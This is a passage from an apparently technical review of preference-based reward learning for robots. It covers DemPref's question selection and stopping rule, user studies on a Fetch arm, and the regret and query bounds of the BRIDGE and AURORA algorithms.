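$H$ is entropy, which measures in bits how unpredictable an answer is. It is 1 when two answers are equally likely and 0 when the answer is certain. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will say. The second is the person's own uncertainty when answering, averaged over the weights the person might have. A question scores well if the robot can't predict the answer but the person can give it confidently.

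Suppose the robot has two equally likely hypotheses: the person cares mainly about height, or mainly about distance from the box. Question A shows two nearly identical reaches. Question B shows a low reach that passes close to the box and a high reach that stays well clear of it.

| Question | Chance of choosing the first reach if height matters most | Chance if distance from the box matters most | Volume removal | Information gain |
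|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% | 0.5 | 0 bits |
| B | 95% | 5% | 0.5 | 0.71 bits |

The robot's overall prediction is 50/50 for both questions, so both have a volume removal score of $1 - (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5$, the maximum for two options. The first term of information gain is 1 bit for both. But the second term, the person's own uncertainty, differs. In question A the person is guessing, so the second term is 1 bit and the gain is zero. In question B it is 0.29 bits, which leaves a gain of 0.71 bits.

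*Asking Easy Questions* proves that a pair of identical trajectories always gets the highest possible volume removal score, even though it gives the lowest possible information gain. Volume removal had still worked in practice because the search for the best question usually got stuck on a reasonable one before finding this useless optimum. But the questions could still be very hard to answer. For example, a robot unsure how fast to reach for a plate, between 0 and 10 metres a second, might ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1.

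Christiano and colleagues' disagreement rule would also have selected question B over question A, since the two hypotheses agree about A and disagree sharply about B. But DemPref's hypotheses are samples from an explicit belief about a few weights, so they probably represent the robot's uncertainty much better than a small ensemble of deep networks does.

The program can also let people answer "about equal". To account for this answer, the model adds a threshold below which people don't notice a difference. With the threshold at 1, as in the experiments, the model predicts that people choose "about equal" 46 per cent of the time when two trajectories have the same reward, and 10 per cent when the rewards differ by 3 points. In simulations, this option reduced wrong answers and sped up learning, partly because "about equal" is itself informative.

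### The full algorithm and its stopping rule

The complete version of DemPref works as follows:

1. The person gives one or more demonstrations.
2. The program calculates the belief $b^0$ from them.
3. It searches for the question with the largest information gain minus cost, $I(Q) - c(Q)$.
4. If this difference is negative even for the best question, the program stops and returns its current belief.
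5. Otherwise it shows the trajectories to the person, updates the belief with the answer, and goes back to step 3.

The cost can represent the person's time or how hard a question is to interpret. Suppose each question has a cost of 0.3 bits, and question B is the only one available. Asking it at the start would gain 0.71 bits, so the program asks it. The answer moves the belief from 50/50 to 95/5. Asking it again would gain only 0.17 bits, which is less than the cost, so the program stops.

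*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* proves that this is the best time to stop. On average, a question asked later yields no more information than it would if asked now. So if even the best question isn't worth its cost now, no list of questions can be worth its total cost.

This argument covers questions fixed in advance, but a program can also choose each question after hearing the previous answer. Suppose the rule in the example subtracts 0.2 bits for each question. At a belief of 95/5, another question gains 0.17 bits, so the rule stops. But there is a 9.5 per cent chance that a surprising answer would return the belief to 50/50, and one more question would then gain 0.71 bits. Asking now, and again only after a surprise, has an expected net gain of 0.015 bits, so the rule stops slightly too early here, although the loss is very small.

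A bigger practical problem is setting the cost, because someone has to decide how many bits a minute of a person's time is worth. The researchers tuned the cost on 100 simulated users whose true weights they knew, by checking when learning levelled off. When they tested it on 100 other simulated users, the program stopped close to the best point. Nobody knows a real person's true weights, so a designer would have to set the cost in some other way.

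### Why the demonstration comes first

The theorem about order compares two robots that receive the same demonstrations and ask the same number of questions. It states that a robot that gets the demonstrations first can expect to learn at least as much as one that asks first. The argument has four steps:

1. A demonstration provides the same information whenever it arrives, because the person would give the same one before or after the questions.
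2. The total information is what the demonstration provides plus what the answers add to it. For a fixed set of questions, the order doesn't change this total.
3. Any question that the robot could have asked before the demonstration is still available afterwards.
4. After the demonstration, the robot picks the question that adds the most to what it now knows, so this question adds at least as much as the one it would have picked earlier.

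Suppose the robot doesn't know two weights, one for height and one for distance from the box, and each is equally likely to be high or low. A question about height gains 0.71 bits, as in the earlier example, and a question about the box gains 0.53 bits, because people answer it a little less reliably. The demonstration shows which height the person wants with 95 per cent reliability, the same as an answer about height, but gives no information about the box.

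If the robot asks first, it picks the question about height and gains 0.71 bits. The demonstration then mostly repeats that information and adds only 0.17 bits, for a total of 0.88. If the demonstration comes first, it provides 0.71 bits. Another question about height would then add very little, so the robot asks about the box instead, which brings the total to 1.24 bits.

### Where the proof falls short

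The argument holds for one question but not always for several. Finding the best series of questions takes too much computation, so DemPref picks each question for its immediate gain. Questions picked this way don't necessarily make the best series, and a robot that asks before the demonstration may happen to choose a better series.

A small example shows how this can happen. The probability is one half that a person cares about height, and one half that they care about the box. The robot can ask two of three questions, and the person always answers correctly. The first is whether the person would accept a longer path to stay low, and the second is whether they would accept one to avoid the box. The third combines these by offering a longer path that does both, which the person accepts if they care about either.

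A robot that asks before seeing a demonstration picks the two separate questions, gains 1 bit from each, and then knows everything. If a demonstration comes first and lowers both probabilities to one third, each separate question gives 0.92 bits and the combined question gives 0.99, so the robot asks the combined one. With the best follow-up, it gains 1.53 bits in total, less than the 1.84 it would have gained from the two separate questions.

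If the demonstration is equally likely to raise each probability to two thirds or lower it to one third, the robot learns 1.92 bits on average when the demonstration comes first and 2 bits when the questions come first. The theorem's inequality therefore fails here, but only by about 4 per cent.

In the paper on their software library, Bıyık and colleagues write that starting with demonstrations is proven to be optimal. This claim is safe for a single question, but for several, starting with demonstrations is only a good rule of thumb. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* acknowledges that choosing questions one at a time by information gain has no performance guarantee. *Asking Easy Questions* had claimed that such questions come close to the best possible series, but the later article drops this claim. Even that guarantee would not have been enough to prove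 optimality, because a series close to the best can still be worse than another.

Simulations suggest that this order is a good one. The researchers tested it in four simulated tasks, each with 100 randomly chosen sets of true weights and 15 questions, and measured how closely the learned weights matched the true ones in direction. Giving the demonstration first was consistently better than adding it after the questions, but the differences were small, especially in the Fetch task. Leaving out the demonstration made a much bigger difference, particularly when the robot had asked only a few questions.

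So having a demonstration matters much more than when it arrives. The researchers used only one demonstration because with more, the difference between the two orders became very small. The demonstration was also ideal, since the program picked the trajectory with the highest true reward from its collection. A real person might give a better demonstration after answering some questions, because the robot's clips could show them what the arm can do. In that case, the first step of the argument would no longer hold.

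### What demonstrations saved, and when they hurt

Palan and colleagues first measured the value of demonstrations in three simulations: a car on a motorway, a lunar lander, and the Fetch arm. A program with known weights produced the demonstrations and answered the questions, which the robot chose by volume removal. One demonstration and 10 questions gave about the same accuracy as 30 questions alone for the car, 35 for the lander, and 20 for the arm. These savings are large, but each condition had only eight runs. Palan and colleagues describe 25 questions per run, so the figures of 30 and 35 must come from longer runs or from extending the curves.

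More demonstrations did not always help. Three were better than one for the lander, and for the car during about the first 10 questions. For the Fetch arm, three were worse than one, though still better than none. Palan and colleagues attribute this to the quality of the demonstrations, since good ones are harder to produce for an arm than for a car. The formula for the belief treats each demonstration as independent evidence, so a flaw that appears in all three is counted three times, which makes the error harder to correct with later answers.

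The missing term in the formula may also have contributed. Each additional demonstration concentrates the belief further around the direction of the demonstrated features, and this direction can be wrong even if every demonstration is perfect. Palan and colleagues did not test this explanation. Either way, their advice to start with a single demonstration makes sense for this method, because one demonstration gives the robot a useful starting point without making it too confident.

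They also tried to make better use of poor demonstrations with a method they call iterated correction. The program shows the demonstration alongside two new trajectories, and the person ranks all three. The top-ranked trajectory replaces the demonstration in the next question, so the person always has at least one reasonable trajectory to choose from.

To test this, they generated 100 demonstrations for the car and for the lander, and kept the best and the worst of each. With the worst lander demonstration, 10 questions with iterated correction did as well as about 20 without it. For the car, the method without correction needed far more than 25 questions. The benefit of correction was smaller with good demonstrations, and for the lander it was not statistically significant. This is evidence that comparisons can make up for a bad demonstration, but only when the person's answers fit the assumed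 model.

### Fifteen people and a real arm

Palan and colleagues then asked 15 people to train the physical Fetch robot with two methods. For inverse reinforcement learning, each person gave five demonstrations by keyboard, and the program learned a reward from them alone. For DemPref, each person gave one demonstration and answered 15 questions. The researchers had chosen these amounts so that both methods would reach similar accuracy with a simulated user. The robot then learned a policy in simulation for each reward and carried it out on the real arm, in a slightly different setting from the one used for training.

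People judged that the DemPref robot did the task better and said they would rather use DemPref again (p = 0.02 for both). Many had found the arm hard to control with a keyboard. The robot trained only on demonstrations often didn't try to reach the goal. Its reward put too much weight on avoiding the box, and in one test the box was closer to the arm than it had been during training.

But people did not rate DemPref as easier to use. The program took about 45 seconds to generate each question, or around 11 minutes of waiting over 15 questions. One person also found it hard to tell what the comparisons were about.

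The study shows that one demonstration with questions can beat five demonstrations alone. But it tested only those two combinations, not questions alone, so the evidence that the demonstration itself helps comes from simulations. The gap might also have been smaller if people had had an easier way to control the arm.

Another study tested whether information gain produces easier questions. Fifteen people answered questions about the simulated car and a simulated robot that throws objects into baskets, and 12 people answered questions about the real Fetch arm. For each task, the program mixed 15 questions chosen by volume removal with 15 chosen by information gain, and participants did not know which were which.

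People found the information gain questions significantly easier in all three tasks. They could also tell the two options apart more often, although this difference was significant only in the two simulations. In these simulations, people preferred the behaviour the robot learned from the information gain questions. The researchers did not compare the learned behaviours on the real arm because calculating the best trajectories would have taken too long.

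The size of the advantage depends partly on how weak volume removal is. *Asking Easy Questions* reports that, in simulations, information gain led to far fewer wrong answers than volume removal, but only slightly fewer than random questions. Bıyık's later overview, *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, reports a tenfold improvement in data efficiency over earlier methods such as volume removal. This is plausible for a baseline that sometimes selects nearly meaningless questions, but it does not imply a tenfold saving over choosing questions at random.

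No one in these studies used the complete algorithm. The people who trained the arm with DemPref answered questions chosen by volume removal rather than information gain. The study of information gain had no demonstration stage, and the stopping rule was tested only with simulated users. The case for combining all three parts is reasonable, but it rests on simulations and human tests of separate parts.

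### What the reward and the human model leave out

DemPref can learn only what its features describe. If a person dislikes jerky movements and no feature measures jerkiness, the robot will treat their answers as evidence about height or distance. More questions won't fix this, and may make the robot more confident in the wrong weights.

A linear reward also assumes that more of a feature is always better or always worse. A person may want the arm to pass at a medium height, high enough to clear a cup but low enough to avoid a lamp. No single weight on height can express this. An engineer can add a feature for distance from the ideal height, but then has to know that height in advance, which is the kind of preference the questions were meant to find out.

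The program also needs an accurate model of how people make mistakes. The example with question B assumed that people answer correctly 95 per cent of the time, so one answer moved the belief to 95/5. If the person is tired and answers correctly only 70 per cent of the time, the belief should move only to 70/30. A program that still moves it to 95/5 becomes overconfident and stops asking too soon. The program can learn some properties of a user, such as the smallest difference they notice, and in simulations "about equal" answers still helped when it had to learn this threshold. But in the study of information gain, the researchers had people rank the features first to make their answers consistent. People may be less consistent outside a laboratory.

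*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* mentions a finding by Habibian and colleagues that questions chosen for information gain, although easy to answer, may mislead people into thinking that the robot doesn't understand things it has already learned. For example, a robot that already knows the person wants the arm low might ask about the box by showing two high reaches. The robot can learn about the box from the person's choice, but the person may conclude that it has ignored everything they said about height. They might then answer differently to correct a mistake the robot isn't making, or lose patience.

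### What the group changed by 2025

Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, removed the linear restriction. They used a Gaussian process, a flexible statistical model that predicts each trajectory's reward and the uncertainty of that prediction, based on the assumption that similar trajectories have similar rewards. They tested it on a robot arm that plays a version of mini-golf with eight targets. A linear reward based on the speed and angle of the shot can't represent an arbitrary ranking of the targets, but a Gaussian process can represent one using the same two features.

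They still chose questions by information gain, but the system learned from comparisons alone. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* notes that adding demonstrations to this kind of model may be difficult. The more flexible reward therefore meant giving up DemPref's first stage. The method also still depended on a few hand-made features, because using many would require too much computation.

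To reduce waiting, the group developed ways of generating several questions at once. The program looks for a set that is both informative and varied, because the highest-scoring questions are often nearly identical and one answer makes the rest redundant. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that people then have to answer more questions in total, since the program can't use the first answer in a batch to choose the second question. But given the complaints about 45-second waits, a few extra answers may be worthwhile.

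Choosing questions by information gain favours learning anything about the weights, even if it makes no difference to what the robot should do. If two sets of weights lead to the same best trajectory, the robot can follow it without determining which set is correct. The group's library therefore includes other researchers' rules for choosing questions that help find the best behaviour directly. These can require fewer questions when finding that behaviour is the only goal.

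Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, applied this idea to questions a robot asks while working. The robot first learns how valuable each action would be for many possible tasks. During use, it tracks how likely each task is to be the one the person wants, and considers asking them to choose between two possible next actions. For each pair, it calculates how much the answer would increase its expected reward, so a question has no value if the answer wouldn't change what the robot does next, however much information it gives. The robot asks the best question only if the expected gain exceeds a set threshold.

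In a driving simulation, this method scored higher and needed fewer questions than asking at random or whenever the robot was uncertain. Like DemPref, it looks only one question ahead, since it calculates the value of an answer as if it would never ask again. Myers and colleagues point out that another simplification tends to overestimate future rewards, so the two errors may partly cancel out.

The group also let people say how strongly they prefer a trajectory, or suggest an improvement in ordinary language. According to Bıyık, learning from language took almost half the time of learning from comparisons, because people needed to watch only one trajectory at a time and could choose what to comment on. Some later systems, from the group and elsewhere, let the learner choose among several kinds of question.

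Demonstrations have also become easier to give. The keyboard was a major source of frustration in the 2019 study. In the same overview, Bıyık describes a method called HAND that avoids the keyboard by letting a person show the task with their own hand. The program tracks the hand on video, finds pieces of the robot's earlier recordings with similar movements, and adjusts an existing policy to match them. Bıyık reports that these demonstrations take about a fifth as long as steering the robot remotely, and that the robot can learn a long task in under four minutes. HAND needs a large store of earlier robot recordings, whereas DemPref could start with a single demonstration and three hand-made features.

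## Two algorithms with proofs: what demonstrations and selective asking save

The theorem behind DemPref concerns the order of demonstrations and questions, not how much either saves. Two other algorithms have proven quantitative bounds. Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi (2025), in *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, present BRIDGE, which clones an expert and then improves the clone with comparisons. They prove an upper bound on the regret of the comparison stage that falls as the number of demonstrations rises. Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023), in *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries*, use no demonstrations. Their learner decides at every step whether to ask a question, and they prove upper bounds on both its regret and the number of questions it asks.

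In this literature, $T$ is the number of rounds of learning and $H$ is the number of steps in a trajectory.

### How BRIDGE narrows the search

The proof for BRIDGE assumes a world with a finite number of states and actions. As in DemPref, a trajectory's score is a weighted sum of known features, the learner has to find the weights, and the person's answers follow the Bradley–Terry model. A policy's score $s(\pi)$ is the average score of the trajectories it produces. The algorithm has six steps:

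1. The learner clones the expert from $n$ demonstrations. It also counts which states followed each action, which gives it a rough model of how the world responds.
2. It keeps only the policies that behave similarly to the clone. This group is the confidence set.
3. It fits the weights to all the answers so far.
4. It sets aside any policy that scores worse than another one in the set by more than its remaining uncertainty could explain.
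5. From the rest, it picks the two policies whose comparison involves the most uncertainty.
6. It runs both, and the person chooses the better trajectory. Steps 3 to 6 repeat for $T$ rounds.

To decide which policies are similar to the clone, BRIDGE uses the Hellinger distance $D$ between the trajectories that two policies produce:

$$D^2 = 1 - \sum_{\tau} \sqrt{P_1(\tau)\,P_2(\tau)}$$

Here $P_1(\tau)$ and $P_2(\tau)$ are the probabilities of trajectory $\tau$ under the two policies. If both policies are deterministic, $D^2$ is the chance that a run reaches a state where they would act differently. If that happens in 4 runs out of 100, $D^2$ is 0.04 and $D$ is 0.2.

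Macuglia and colleagues prove that the set of policies within a certain radius of the clone contains the expert's policy with high probability, and that this radius shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of demonstrations. With four times as many demonstrations, a radius of 0.2 becomes 0.1. The set then contains only policies that differ from the clone in at most 1 run out of 100, instead of 4.

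The uncertainty in step 5 comes partly from the weights and partly from the model of the world. For the weights, BRIDGE keeps a matrix $V$ that records how far earlier pairs differed in each feature. Suppose 99 earlier pairs differed by one unit in the height of a robot arm, and none differed in its distance from a box. With a starting value of 1 for each feature, the diagonal entries of $V$ are 100 and 1. A new pair that differs by one unit in height then has an uncertainty of $\sqrt{1/100} = 0.1$. A pair that differs by one unit in distance has an uncertainty of 1, so BRIDGE ranks it higher. For the model of the world, BRIDGE adds a bonus for policies that visit states and actions that are rare in its data.

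Steps 3 to 6 come largely from *Dueling RL* (2023), in which Saha, Pacchiano and Lee studied the same kind of learning without demonstrations. Their learner chooses its pairs from all possible policies, so it may have to try very bad ones. BRIDGE adds the confidence set and starts with a model of the world built from the demonstrations.

### Why each comparison costs less

Regret in this setting counts what the learner loses by running the policies it wants to compare:

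$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[\, s(\pi^*) - \frac{s(\pi_t^1) + s(\pi_t^2)}{2} \,\right]$$

The best policy is $\pi^*$, and $\pi_t^1$ and $\pi_t^2$ are the two policies that the learner runs in round $t$. Suppose the best policy scores 10. If the learner compares policies that score 8 and 4, it loses 4 points. If both policies come from a small set around a good clone and score 9.8 and 9.6, it loses only 0.3. The person answers one question in either case, but in the second case the robot behaves well while it learns.

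BRIDGE asks the person one question in every round, and its bound does not limit the total, so the smaller loss does not mean fewer questions. Similar policies are also harder to tell apart. If two trajectories differ in score by 0.1, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that the person picks the better one only 52.5 per cent of the time, so the answer contains very little information. Demonstrations may still save questions by leaving fewer policies to choose between, but the proof measures only the value lost.

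### What the bound gives for 10 and 1,000 demonstrations

The main theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R_T \le \tilde{O}\left( \sqrt{T}\,\sqrt{\log\left(1 + \frac{T}{n}\right)} + \frac{\sqrt{T}}{\sqrt{n\,\gamma_{\min}}} \right)$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $R_T$ is the total regret over $T$ rounds of comparison.
- $n$ is the number of demonstrations.
- $\gamma_{\min}$ is the minimum visitation probability. At any given step, the expert reaches each combination of state and action either never or with at least this probability.
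- $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails.
- $\tilde{O}$ means that the formula leaves out constants and some logarithmic factors.

The first term mainly reflects what the learner loses while it finds the weights, and the second what it loses because its model of the world is inaccurate. For 200 rounds and a minimum visitation probability of 0.05, the terms are:

| Demonstrations | First term | Second term | Sum |
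|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24.7 | 20.0 | 44.7 |
| 1,000 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 8.0 |

Using a hundred times as many demonstrations reduces the sum by a factor of 5.6. These numbers leave out constants that depend on the number of states, actions, features and steps. The constants can be very large, so the numbers are not forecasts of regret. The constants also differ between the two terms, so even the factor of 5.6 is only an illustration.

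The second term depends strongly on the minimum visitation probability. A value of 0.05 means that everything the expert does at a given step happens in at least one run in 20. If the expert sometimes recovers from an accident that happens once in 1,000 runs, the value is at most 0.001, and the second term for 1,000 demonstrations rises from 2.0 to at least 14.1. Experts should demonstrate rare recoveries to counter distribution shift, but these recoveries weaken the guarantee.

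The full theorem in the appendix is also weaker than the headline version. It contains terms that fall only as $n^{-1/4}$, so a hundred times as many demonstrations reduce them by a factor of about 3, not 10. Another result in the appendix claims that regret almost stops growing with $T$ if the learner already knows how the world responds. But between two steps, the proof drops a factor of $\sqrt{T}$ that the main theorem keeps, so the claim does not hold as stated.

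The radius is an even bigger practical problem. The smallest test world has five states, four actions and eight steps, and the learner gets two demonstrations. At a confidence level of 95 per cent, the theorem's formula gives a radius of more than 140. The Hellinger distance can't exceed 1, so the set would contain every policy. Even 100,000 demonstrations would not bring the radius below 1. The proof shows how the benefit grows with more data, but the radius it gives is too large to use on a small problem.

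### Simulated tests

Macuglia and colleagues tested BRIDGE in four simulated environments:

| Environment | Task | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| StarMDP | Move between five connected states | 2 |
| Gridworld | Cross a 4 × 4 grid to a goal and avoid penalties | 10 |
| Reacher | Move the tip of a two-jointed arm to a target | 20 |
| Ant | Make a four-legged body walk forward | 30 |

The baselines were behavioural cloning as Foster and colleagues analysed it, and the algorithm from *Dueling RL*. Macuglia and colleagues found no public code for either, so they implemented both themselves. BRIDGE had lower cumulative regret than both in all four environments.

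A program, rather than people, compared the trajectories using the true reward, and in Reacher and Ant it always preferred the one with the higher reward. The proof allows for inconsistent answers, but these two experiments did not include any. The program compared each chosen pair of policies 10 times per round. Over 200 rounds, that makes 2,000 comparisons, which would take a person 1.7 to 2.8 hours at the speed of Christiano and colleagues' contractors.

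The version of BRIDGE for Reacher and Ant differs considerably from the one in the proof. A continuous task has too many policies to list, so Macuglia and colleagues created candidates by adding small or large random changes to the clone. The learner then compared the candidate that currently looked best with a random one, which worked slightly better than comparing the most uncertain pair. Choosing questions by uncertainty also brought no clear advantage over a simpler rule in the Atari experiments.

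The experiments also measured regret differently from the theorem. They measured it for the policy that the learner currently considers best, which it might not run at all, instead of for the two policies that it runs. The results show that BRIDGE found good policies sooner than the baselines, but they do not directly test the claim that the policies it runs for comparison incur less regret.

The experiments lack a useful baseline, a learner that starts from the clone and improves it with comparisons but has no confidence set. Without it, we can't separate the benefit of the set from the benefit of simply having demonstrations. In Gridworld, the setup gave the baseline without demonstrations a much larger search, because it chose from 1,000 policies made up of BRIDGE's own set of fewer than 50 plus random ones.

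### Radius, noisy demonstrations and features

In Reacher, BRIDGE worked best with an intermediate radius. With a large radius, the set excluded few policies and BRIDGE performed much like the baseline without demonstrations. When the radius was too small, the set lost the best candidates and regret rose again. The theorem's formula is too loose to help a designer choose the radius. More demonstrations also lowered regret in Reacher, because the clone and the candidates around it were better.

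To test poor demonstrations, Macuglia and colleagues replaced some of the expert's actions in Gridworld with random ones. They then measured what percentage of policies remained in the confidence set:

| Demonstrations | No random actions | 10% random | 20% random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| 20 | 92.4 | 96.2 | 99.0 |
| 40 | 58.5 | 80.4 | 95.3 |
| 80 | 28.9 | 66.3 | 92.0 |
| 1,000 | 8.0 | 65.6 | 95.4 |

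With clean demonstrations, the set shrank steadily as demonstrations were added. With 10 per cent random actions, going from 80 demonstrations to 1,000 made almost no difference, and with 20 per cent the demonstrations ruled out very little. So moderate noise can cancel most of the benefit of extra data. This failure is fairly safe, because the learner keeps most policies and can still rely on comparisons. But the table shows only the size of the set, not how often it contained the best policy.

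The number of policies that demonstrations rule out also depends heavily on the settings. Ten clean demonstrations ruled out almost none here, but in the main Gridworld experiment ten left fewer than 50 of 500,000 randomly sampled policies. The two experiments must have used different radii or groups of policies.

The choice of features mattered a lot for BRIDGE in Reacher. The best features were the squared distance to the target and the squared size of the movements, which closely match the true reward. With general features, such as the average state and action, BRIDGE learned more slowly and ended with worse policies. Like DemPref, BRIDGE can't learn preferences that its features don't describe, and designing the better features required knowing most of the reward in advance.

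### What comparisons add to a perfect expert

BRIDGE's theorem assumes that the demonstrator already follows the best policy for the preferences the learner is trying to find. The comparisons can therefore only correct mistakes the clone makes because it had too few demonstrations, and cannot make it better than the demonstrator.

It is therefore unclear whether the comparisons are worth asking for. For an expert who always takes the same action in the same state, Foster and colleagues proved that the clone's loss per run shrinks as $1/n$. If the learner ran only the clone for $T$ rounds, its total loss would grow as $T/n$. When there are more demonstrations than rounds, the first term of BRIDGE's bound is roughly $T/\sqrt{n}$, which is larger. For 200 rounds and 1,000 demonstrations, these expressions give 0.2 for the clone and 6.3 for BRIDGE.

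The missing constants could change the result for a particular problem, but not the trend. BRIDGE's bound grows more slowly with $T$, so it becomes the better one after roughly $n^2$ rounds, which is 100 rounds for 10 demonstrations and a million for 1,000. With a perfect, consistent expert, the proven advantage of comparisons is therefore limited to cases with few demonstrations and many rounds.

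BRIDGE probably performs better than its bound guarantees. For policies that always act the same way in the same state, the loss depends on how often they disagree, which is $D^2$. The proof uses the larger quantity $D$, so a more careful analysis might give a bound that also shrinks as $1/n$. That would strengthen the theoretical case for the confidence set, but the comparisons would still correct little once the clone is accurate.

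When the expert isn't perfect, comparisons could add something that the demonstrations lack, but the guarantee no longer holds. The set is likely to contain the expert's policy but may exclude the best one. If the best policy scores 10 and the best policy in the set scores 9, the learner loses at least one point per round, or at least 200 points over 200 rounds, and no answer can restore the excluded policy.

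More demonstrations make this worse. As the set shrinks around the expert, it eventually excludes every policy that behaves noticeably better. In the Atari game Enduro, permanently stored demonstrations similarly held agents back. In DemPref, demonstrations make some weights less likely without ruling them out, so later answers can correct a misleading demonstration. A larger radius would give BRIDGE some of the same flexibility but would reduce the savings in the theorem.

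The theorem also assumes that the expert's policy is among the policies the learner considers. This is easy to arrange in the small worlds. StarMDP, for example, has only 1,024 policies of the kind BRIDGE considers. In Reacher and Ant, the candidates are random variations of the clone, so they may not include the expert's policy.

### Deciding whether to ask at all

BRIDGE chooses what to ask but asks in every round. Sekhari and colleagues designed AURORA to skip questions whose answers would not change what the learner does. They start with a contextual bandit, a problem in which the learner's actions do not affect the situations it faces later. In each round $t$, the learner sees a situation $x_t$ and picks two actions. It can then ask an expert which is better, though the answer may be wrong.

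AURORA works with a collection of functions that might describe the expert's preferences. Each function $f(x,a,b)$ gives a number between −1 and 1 for how much better action $a$ is than action $b$ in situation $x$. After each answer, AURORA updates a running prediction, and it keeps only the functions that have stayed close to these predictions:

$$\sum_{s \in Q} (p_s - v_s)^2 \le \beta$$

Here $Q$ contains the earlier rounds in which the learner asked. For the pair of actions in round $s$, $p_s$ is the running prediction and $v_s$ is the function's value. $\beta$ is the total squared difference that AURORA allows. If a function gives 0.1 for a pair and the running prediction was 0.4, that question adds 0.09 to the function's total.

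AURORA then finds the best action in the current situation according to each remaining function. If the functions disagree, it makes a query. Otherwise, it takes the action they agree on.

Suppose a robot has to pick up a cup whose handle faces the gripper. One remaining function rates the handle much higher than the rim, and another rates it slightly higher. The handle is the better choice under both, so the robot picks the cup up by the handle without asking. If the handle is against a wall, the best action may be gripping the rim under one function and turning the cup first under another, in which case the robot asks.

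An information-gain rule might have asked in both situations, so AURORA's condition is closer to the rule of Myers and colleagues.

When AURORA asks, it first chooses both actions at random from those that might still be best, and adds up an estimate of how much worse these choices could be than the best action. Once the total reaches a limit proportional to $\sqrt{T}$, it starts to favour actions that look good. With four possible actions and a typical setting, an action that seems 0.5 worse than the best might then have a 7 per cent chance of selection, and one that seems only 0.05 worse might have a 20 per cent chance.

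### Bounds on regret and on questions

With high probability, AURORA satisfies both of these bounds:

$$\text{Regret} \le \tilde{O}\left( \min\left\{ \sqrt{AT\beta},\; \frac{A^2\beta^2 d}{\Delta} \right\} \right)$$

$$\text{Questions} \le \tilde{O}\left( \min\left\{ T,\; \frac{A^3\beta^3 d^2}{\Delta^2} \right\} \right)$$

$A$ is the number of actions, and $\Delta$ is the gap, the smallest margin by which the best action beats any other in any situation. The eluder dimension $d$ measures how complicated the possible preference functions are. It is the length of the longest series of examples in which the earlier examples never fully determine the value of the next. For a weighted sum of features, $d$ is small and grows roughly with the number of features.

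Suppose there are 10,000 rounds, $d$ is 4 and the gap is 0.2. If we leave out $A$, $\beta$ and the hidden factors, the bound on questions is $16/0.04 = 400$, so the learner asks in at most 4 per cent of rounds. The bound on regret is $4/0.2 = 20$, compared with $\sqrt{T} = 100$ for the general case. If the gap is 0.02, the formula gives 40,000 questions, more than the number of rounds, so it guarantees no saving.

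The omitted factors make the bound much larger. With four actions, $A^3$ is 64, which turns 400 questions into 25,600, and $\beta$ raises the number further. The bound would then guarantee a saving only over a much longer period. The main result is that, apart from logarithmic factors, the number of questions can stop growing after a certain point even if the learner keeps working. This is little help in estimating how many questions a person would answer in the first week.

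Selective asking doesn't make worst-case regret grow faster. An earlier algorithm by Saha and Krishnamurthy has the same worst-case rate but asks in every round. However, selective asking can't save many questions on every problem. Sekhari and colleagues prove that for any algorithm with the best worst-case regret, there is a problem with a very small gap in which the number of questions must grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

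A weakness of the query condition is that near-ties produce the most questions. If two ways of gripping a cup are almost equally good, choosing the worse one does little harm, but the learner needs many answers to tell which is better. With a gap of 0.02, an expert whose answers follow the Bradley–Terry model picks the better action only 50.5 per cent of the time. If the two actions are exactly equal, AURORA may never stop asking.

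Sekhari and colleagues give a version of the theorem that allows some near-ties, but the number of questions can then grow with the square of the number of rounds with near-ties. A practical system could stop asking once the possible loss is small enough, or let the expert answer "about equal", as DemPref does, but either change would require a new proof.

### How a learner can surpass its expert

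Sekhari and colleagues extend AURORA to tasks with many steps by running a separate copy of it for each step, and call the result AURORAE. In a task with 50 steps, the first copy learns what to do at the first step, the second learns what to do at the second step, and so on. Each copy decides separately whether to query the expert. If it does, the expert compares two possible actions, and the learner then takes one of the two at random.

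The expert judges action $a$ in state $x$ by $Q^{e}(x,a)$, the total reward expected if the learner took that action and the expert then did the rest of the task. For example, an expert asked whether a robot should grip a cup or turn it first imagines taking over after each action and chooses the one that would lead to the better result.

The bound on questions is $H$ times the one for AURORA. The bound on regret, measured against the expert this time, is also $H$ times as large, but with a subtraction:

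$$\text{Regret} \le \tilde{O}\left( H \cdot \min\left\{ \sqrt{AT\beta},\; \frac{A^2\beta^2 d}{\Delta} \right\} \right) - \text{Adv}_T$$

$\text{Adv}_T$ is the sum, over the states the learner reaches, of how much better the best action is than what the expert would normally do. It is zero if the expert always takes the best action, and positive if the expert can recognise a better action than the one they usually take.

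Suppose once in every run, the expert grips a cup in a way that earns 7 points, but would correctly judge that turning it first earns 7.5. Over 1,000 runs, $\text{Adv}_T$ is 500. If the rest of the bound is 200, the regret is at most −300, so the learner earns at least 300 points more than the expert would have. A learner that only copies the expert's actions can't make this improvement, because the expert never demonstrates turning the cup. Earlier algorithms with a similar guarantee needed the expert's actions and a reward signal, but AURORAE needs only comparisons.

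This formalizes the idea that judging can be easier than doing. Brown and colleagues' work on ranked demonstrations showed in experiments that a learner can surpass its demonstrator, and AURORAE shows one set of conditions under which it provably does. But AURORAE does not guarantee that the learner finds the best policy, because each comparison assumes that the expert takes over after one action. If a shortcut requires two unusual moves in a row and the expert would turn back after the first, the expert will rate that first move as a mistake.

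The assumptions about the expert are also demanding. The expert has to predict the long-term result of a single action, whereas the contractors in the Atari experiments made mistakes even when judging short clips of what had actually happened. The expert also has to be available throughout, because the learner may stop at any step and wait for an answer. If the simplified bound of 400 questions applied to each of 50 steps, there would be 20,000 questions, which would take 17 to 28 hours to answer at three to five seconds each.

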